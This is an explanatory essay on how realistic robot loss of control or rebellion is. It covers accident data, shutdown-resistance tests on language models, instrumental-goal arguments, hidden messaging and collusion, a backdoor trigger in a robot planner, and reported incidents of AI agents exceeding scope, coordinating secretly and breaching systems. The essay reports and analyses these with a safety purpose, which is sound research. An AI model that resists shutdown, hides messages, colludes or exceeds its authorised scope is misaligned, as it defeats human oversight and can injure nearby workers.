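Ten published cases are not a random sample, and malfunctions do injure people. Lee and colleagues attribute 35 of the Korean accidents to operating mistakes or robot malfunctions, without separating the two, and another 26 to breakdowns and faulty repairs. Together these are 17% of the total. Some accidents they attribute to unsafe conditions may also have involved a fault.

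Nearly all of this evidence comes from robots with fixed programs. Layne writes that most of the deaths he found appeared to involve traditional industrial robots, and his data end in 2017, before language-model planners existed. The records therefore can't show how often a learned controller takes a forbidden route or picks up the wrong object. Future records might not either, because a report that a robot struck a worker looks the same whether or not the robot was on its approved route. Suresh and colleagues suggest that injury reports should include the robot's model number. For a robot with a learned controller, investigators would also need the software version, the order it was carrying out and a log of its commands.

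## How realistic robot loss of control or rebellion is

Karel Čapek introduced the word "robot" in his 1920 play *R.U.R.*, in which the robots rebel and things end badly for the humans (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026, *What “Safe Robot” Means*). A rebellion here means many machines acting together against the people in charge of them. None of the industrial accidents described above looked like a rebellion, but most of the robots involved ran fixed programs, so these accidents are weak evidence about robots that plan for themselves.

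How realistic loss of control seems depends partly on what the term covers, and *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) finds no common, workable definition in AI research or other safety-critical industries. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines it broadly, to cover people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, 2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it much more narrowly, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control extremely costly or impossible.

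If the tote robot's software hangs while it is moving and its stop circuit has failed, the staff have lost control of it in the everyday sense. This would not be loss of control under the narrow definition, because they can block it in with pallets and wait for the battery to run down.

### Four scenarios

| Scenario | Capabilities needed | Barriers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One robot exceeds its task | None beyond an ordinary error or shortcut | Plan checks, authorisation gate, safety controller, supervisor | Frequent in tests of learned controllers |
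| An outsider commands a fleet | A skilled attacker and a weakness in the robots' software or network | Signed missions, separate networks, stop circuits | Disclosed weaknesses and laboratory attacks |
| A model resists being stopped | Information that a stop is coming, and access to something that can prevent it | A stop that bypasses the model | Software tests and one robot demonstration |
| Many robots act together against people | Long-term planning, coordination, evading oversight, and a supply of power and parts | All of the above, and dependence on people | None with robots; partial signs in software |

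The first scenario could happen without any advance in AI. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot making 10,000 movements a day makes 100 mistakes a day even if it acts as intended 99% of the time. A few of those mistakes could send the tote robot down the packers' walkway. This could kill someone, but the robot would halt as soon as a scanner or a packer triggered the stop.

In the second scenario, the robot follows an attacker's commands and needs no intentions of its own. In August 2026, a security researcher published a way to take full control of Unitree's G1 humanoid from Bluetooth range without a password, according to Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) adds that nobody had verified which software versions fix it. The fleet software weaknesses described earlier are more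 serious because they could give someone on another continent access to every robot at once, while a Bluetooth attack can reach only nearby robots.

The third scenario can happen only if the stop request passes through the planner's software, as it does with the tablet icon described earlier. The planner may then have both the information and the access it needs to interfere with it.

The fourth scenario would require far more abilities than the earlier ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists abilities that could contribute to loss of control, including deception, recognizing tests, evading oversight, persuading people and self-copying. A system would have to combine several of these over a long period in the real world. Robots acting against people would also have to keep their bodies working while those people tried to stop them.

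People can also give up control without any machine opposing them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes passively ceding control in its definition of loss of control, and adds that people could deliberately release highly autonomous systems. A hospital could cede control passively by dismissing its porters. It could still stop its delivery robots, but managers may be reluctant to do so because patients would get no meals. Such dependence seems more likely than a rebellion, and no safety function addresses it.

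### Goals that help with almost any task

The case for concern begins with instrumental goals, which help a system achieve its other goals. A robot needs power and working parts whether it delivers totes, cleans floors or carries meals. It also needs to stay switched on, so a capable planner could have a reason to avoid shutdown even though nobody gave it that goal.

Suppose the tote robot's planner scores its options only by the deliveries they produce. Let g be the chance that staff will stop the robot if it does nothing to prevent this, f the smaller chance if it interferes, and U the value of the work it could still do. Interfering then gains

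(g − f) × U

If g is 0.9, f is 0.2 and one tote is left to deliver, interfering is worth 0.7 of a delivery. The gain is positive for any useful work, and the calculation doesn't involve fear of death or dislike of people.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved a more general result, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines in detail. Thornley makes six assumptions about an agent's preferences, including that they are consistent and that the agent cares only about what follows from manipulating its off switch. Under those assumptions, an agent that expects a better outcome from staying on will reliably try to prevent shutdown, and one that expects a better outcome from shutdown will try to cause it.

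Sinha and colleagues, who are roboticists, list power seeking, deception and collusion as risks that could arise. For example, a robot with hard tasks might try to obtain more computing power. They expect the incentive to gather resources to grow when robots work for long periods in uncertain conditions, because spare resources are useful whatever happens next. Unlike chatbots, robots can also gather physical resources. A mild example in a warehouse would be a robot that occupies a charger before it needs to, so that another robot runs out of power.

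Sinha and colleagues point out that collusion can emerge from simple reward-based training, and that language models can hide messages in ordinary-looking text. Robots could also hide them in gestures and images. Some related evidence comes from software tests, reported by Fortune (2026), in which models disobeyed their instructions in order to keep other models running.

Thousands of robots can run the same model, so they may act alike without colluding. Suppose each of fifty robots has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking the packers' walkway on a given day. If those chances are independent, five or more robots will do it on the same day about once in 500 million days. But if an update teaches all fifty to treat the walkway as a shortcut, they may all take it on the first morning a pallet blocks the lane. This would look coordinated to the packers, even if the robots had exchanged no messages.

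An attacker can also reach many robots through one shared model. Researchers at Binghamton University planted a hidden trigger in a planner that made a robot carry out a harmful step instead of a harmless one, according to Popular Science's *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers*. They tested it with a plastic hand. An employer that buys its planner from another company could find such a trigger hard to detect, since the planner behaves normally unless the trigger is activated.

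The same update channel lets a manufacturer correct every robot in an afternoon. Whether sharing a model makes the robots safer depends largely on how the manufacturer releases updates. If it sends a new version to one robot, then to five, then to the rest, a bad update should show up while the other robots are still running the old version. Releasing updates in stages works less well for a fault that appears only in rare conditions, or a trigger that an attacker saves for later.

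### Why models resisted shutdown in tests

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) describes more than 100,000 software trials with thirteen language models. In some trials, models acted to prevent a shutdown that would have interrupted their task. The researchers' organisation, Palisade Research, also gave a demonstration with a robot dog, and its director discusses the digital and physical tests in The Cognitive Revolution's *All Compute Is Food*.

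There are three main explanations for why models resist shutdown. They may place some value on their own survival. They may resist only because they have an unfinished task, as in the delivery calculation above. Or they may have received conflicting instructions to finish the task and to allow the shutdown, with no clear indication of which matters more.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes an attempt to tell these apart. Its interpretability team, which studies how models produce their answers, ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model was working through maths problems when it received notice of a shutdown. The team ran each version 1,000 times:

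| What the model had been told | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| It might receive a shutdown notice and must comply | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| To shut down only after submitting its answers | 100% |

The 7% overstates how much the model resisted, because the team counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including an attempt by the model to hand in its answers early. The fourth row is the most informative, because if the model had a strong drive to survive, telling it that it was about to be wiped should have brought the resistance back. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs with the clearer instructions.

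The models may not have treated the threat as real. In a third of the non-compliant runs without an advance warning, Gemini's written reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. With the warning, there were fewer non-compliant runs, but this share rose to 89%. A model that reasons this way in a test may be either more or less likely to comply on a warehouse floor.

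These results suggest that unfinished tasks and unclear instructions are likelier causes of refusals than self-preservation, though Google DeepMind does not rule out a mild preference for survival or claim that its wording would work everywhere. A true refusal rate of up to about 0.3% is compatible with seeing no refusals in 1,000 runs. If staff stopped each of fifty robots ten times a day through the planner, they could see one or two refusals a day at that rate.

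Schlatter and colleagues found that some models resisted being shut down in up to 97% of runs despite an explicit instruction not to interfere. In Google DeepMind's own test, Palisade's wording was less effective than DeepMind's, so compliance depended heavily on how the researchers phrased the instruction. Schlatter and colleagues also found that models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, which is where a robot manufacturer would naturally put a rule about stopping.

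In a comment on Google DeepMind's post, one reader argued that the team had explained away the part that matters. The reader said the model had worked out that a shutdown would obstruct its task, which is instrumental reasoning, and that a clear instruction had only outweighed that reasoning. Developers can't write an instruction against every harmful means to an end, and the reader expects such reasoning to become stronger as companies train models on longer tasks. The team's side replied that a model may resist shutdown because it would interrupt the present job, without having a general tendency to preserve itself, and that this is enough to explain the test results. The reader rejected the distinction because a system that reasons this way about one task can do so about many.

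The distinction hardly matters to a packer in front of the tote robot, because a robot that keeps moving to finish its order can hit them just as hard. It matters much more for judging the risk of rebellion, because a planner that resists only during a delivery has no reason to prepare for next month's shutdown or to help another robot that has finished its work. So far, the shutdown tests support concern about the third scenario but provide little evidence about the fourth.

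### From a maths test to a catastrophe

Thorstad asks whether such results show that AI systems would resist shutdown even when carrying on would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably permanent. He accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations and that some future ones probably will. He gives four reasons why the larger conclusion doesn't follow from Schlatter and colleagues' study:

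- Continuing with the maths problems would not have harmed anyone.
- The study used a single kind of task.
- Once the researchers told the models to allow shutdown, most of the remaining resistance came from one model, Grok 4. It resisted in 72% of runs, compared with 2% for o3 and none for GPT-5.
- Google DeepMind removed the resistance in the models it tested by giving clearer instructions.

The first reason is the strongest. A model might ignore a shutdown notice to finish an arithmetic problem and still comply if someone told it that a person was trapped under the robot. The third is weaker than it looks, because Thorstad's figures come from tests with the instruction in the user's message, and models obeyed less often when it was in the system prompt.

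He also finds a gap in the argument from instrumental goals. Staying on may help with one goal, but a system can have several. If the tote robot's objective also includes a cost D for ignoring a stop request, interfering pays only when

(g − f) × U > D

With the earlier numbers, any D above 0.7 of a delivery removes the incentive. Thorstad compares this with his dog, which would rather eat what it finds in the street but drops it when told to.

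A stop request can also be evidence that continuing is dangerous. Suppose it raises the planner's estimate of the probability of a serious accident from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10, and the objective counts an accident as 100 lost deliveries. Before the request, finishing the delivery is worth 1 − 0.0001 × 100 = 0.99. Afterwards it is worth 1 − 0.1 × 100 = −9, so the planner should stop even if its objective gives no weight to obedience.

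Both replies assume that training has given the system roughly the right objective, but the two sides disagree about whether it has. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár give a mathematical reason to doubt it. Training rewards a system only in the situations it meets, so many objectives would produce the same good behaviour during training. Suppose the system is equally likely to have learned any of them. In a new situation, for each objective that favours shutdown there is another that is identical except that it favours some state the system can keep returning to. If there are many such states, and the system gives enough weight to the future, most of these objectives favour staying on.

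Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these objectives are equally likely. He argues that current models apply what they have learned to new cases, just as a person who has learned not to steal goats will not steal an albino snake merely because they have never seen one. This is a good answer for a language model, which has been trained on many requests to stop something. It is less convincing for the parts of a robot that turn images into movements, because learned controllers perform much worse in unfamiliar homes and when a filter pushes an arm off its usual path.

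Training a system not to care about shutdown can also make it perform worse. Thorstad discusses a method that trains agents to have no preference between running for a longer and a shorter time. In a simple grid world, such an agent randomly chooses whether to extend the game, even when a longer game would let it collect many more coins. A tote robot trained the same way might skip recharging half the time. A stop circuit that bypasses the planner doesn't reduce the planner's performance, so for robots it is a better first response to shutdown resistance than changing the planner's preferences.

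Thorstad argues only that the evidence for catastrophe is incomplete, not that robots are safe. An accident that kills one packer is far below what he means by catastrophe, so his paper weakens the case for the fourth scenario much more than the case for the third.

### Batteries, repairs, networks and stop buttons

Sceptics can also argue that robots depend too heavily on people to escape their control. This is a strong argument against a long rebellion, but a weaker one against a harmful loss of control that lasts only minutes.

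Cutting the power to the building stops a fixed arm, but a tote robot with a four-hour battery could still drive 17 km at 1.2 m/s. Switching off the chargers will stop a fleet of any size that day, but a robot could reach the walkway before then.

The need for repairs sets a longer time limit on robots operating without people. Suppose robots working around the clock break down at random and each needs a person to fix it once every 500 hours on average. Without repairs, about 365 out of 1,000 robots would still be running after three weeks, and about 13 after three months. Robots could delay this by repairing one another, but Rachman and colleagues describe mechanical hands as far less dexterous than human ones. A larger group would also have more robots to strip for parts. They would still need replacement chips, motors and batteries, and people do much of the work of supplying these.

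If a robot's planner runs in a distant data centre, disconnecting the robot from the network cuts it off from the planner. A robot with its model on board can keep operating after it is disconnected, but a supervisor can no longer send it to a safe place. Connecting more robots makes them easier to supervise but also gives an attacker more robots to take over.

Independent stop circuits are the best barrier because the robot's planning software can't override them. However, a fleet of 2,000 robots may lose a few stop functions a year through ordinary faults, and a humanoid needs its balancing software to stop without falling. Someone also has to be able to reach the stop button. At the 2026 World Robot Conference in Beijing, a humanoid lost its remote connection, fell on its back and kept jerking, and staff had to pin it down to switch it off, according to *All alone with a robot*, an opinion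 column in Mint. That was a malfunction, but it shows that an off switch on a robot's body can be hard to use while the robot is moving.

Stopping robots one at a time takes longer in a larger fleet. If one person needs 20 seconds to reach each robot, stopping fifty takes about 17 minutes. A button that stops the whole site solves this problem, provided its signal doesn't pass through the fleet software, which may have failed.

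Another reason for scepticism is that most robots do narrow work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges a setting by how critical the connected systems are, what the AI can reach and what it has permission to do. By all three measures, the tote robot is poorly placed to start a rebellion. Its planner can choose among only a few actions in two zones and a lane, and it isn't connected to critical systems such as those in a hospital ward or power station. However, manufacturers want humanoids to do many jobs in many places, which would require more access and wider permissions.

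Manufacturers also expect to make many more humanoids. Rachman and colleagues cite a projection of around 82,000 shipped in 2026, compared with about 2,500 in 2024. The projection is far above IFR's count of 7,000 full-size humanoids sold in 2025, but the two figures probably count different machines. It would still be unwise to base a safety argument on humanoids being rare. An argument based on tightly limiting what robots are permitted to do can still hold as their numbers grow, but only if employers keep those limits tight when more capable models arrive.

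### Software agents that exceeded their scope

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, concluded that AI systems showed early signs of the abilities needed for loss of control, but not at levels that would enable it. In laboratories, models had disabled simulated oversight and made false statements about what they had done, though they usually failed in basic ways or researchers caught them. The report also said that agents lost track of long tasks, but that finding is quickly becoming outdated. In May 2026, the research organisation METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours.

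Later disclosures made coordination between agents less hypothetical. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into computer systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. In September, OpenAI shelved the release of a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported.

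METR judged that the agents in the Hugging Face attack were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them. That resembles a robot taking the packers' walkway to deliver its tote sooner, except that hundreds of agents acted together. OpenAI then moved to contain them, so the incident was not loss of control in the International Report's sense. But it shows that agents can coordinate on a large scale without permission, even when they aren't trying to overthrow anyone.

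Some of this applies directly to robots and some does not:

| Software agents | Robots at work |
|---|---|
| Pursue a task by unapproved means | Applies, because a robot's planner can be the same kind of model |
| Exploit badly set permissions | Applies wherever the planner can reach the controls or the safety settings |
| Coordinate through messages | Applies if the robots can exchange free-form messages |
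| Run as many copies at once | Applies to the model, but every copy needs a body |
| Work for hours before anyone notices | Applies less, because people nearby can see a robot leave its lane |
| Cause damage that backups can often repair | Does not apply to an injured person |

Restricting what robots can send one another is therefore an easy precaution. The tote robots need to share their positions and which totes they are carrying. A fixed message format with no free-text field can carry that information, and it would leave much less room for hidden coordination.

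Software agents could also gain control of robots by breaking into a fleet manager. The outsider in the second scenario would then be a program, which could work faster than a human intruder and on many sites at once. The incidents disclosed in 2026 involved computer systems, and none of the accounts above describes an agent moving a robot. Still, many robots are more likely to act against people this way than through a rebellion that starts among the robots, because the agent doesn't need long-term cooperation from the robots' own planners. The defences are the same as those against human intruders.

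Experts disagree widely about the most severe outcomes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some consider human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the existing experiments as evidence about component capabilities. Such evidence does not show that current systems could cause full loss of control.

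On present evidence, a rebellion of workplace robots is speculation, but a single robot ignoring a software stop to finish its order is a realistic design risk. If a robot hid from its supervisor that it had departed from its task, or prepared for a stop before anyone had ordered one, that would be a reason to take rebellion more seriously. Investigators could recognise either behaviour only if they had a log that the robot's planning software couldn't edit.
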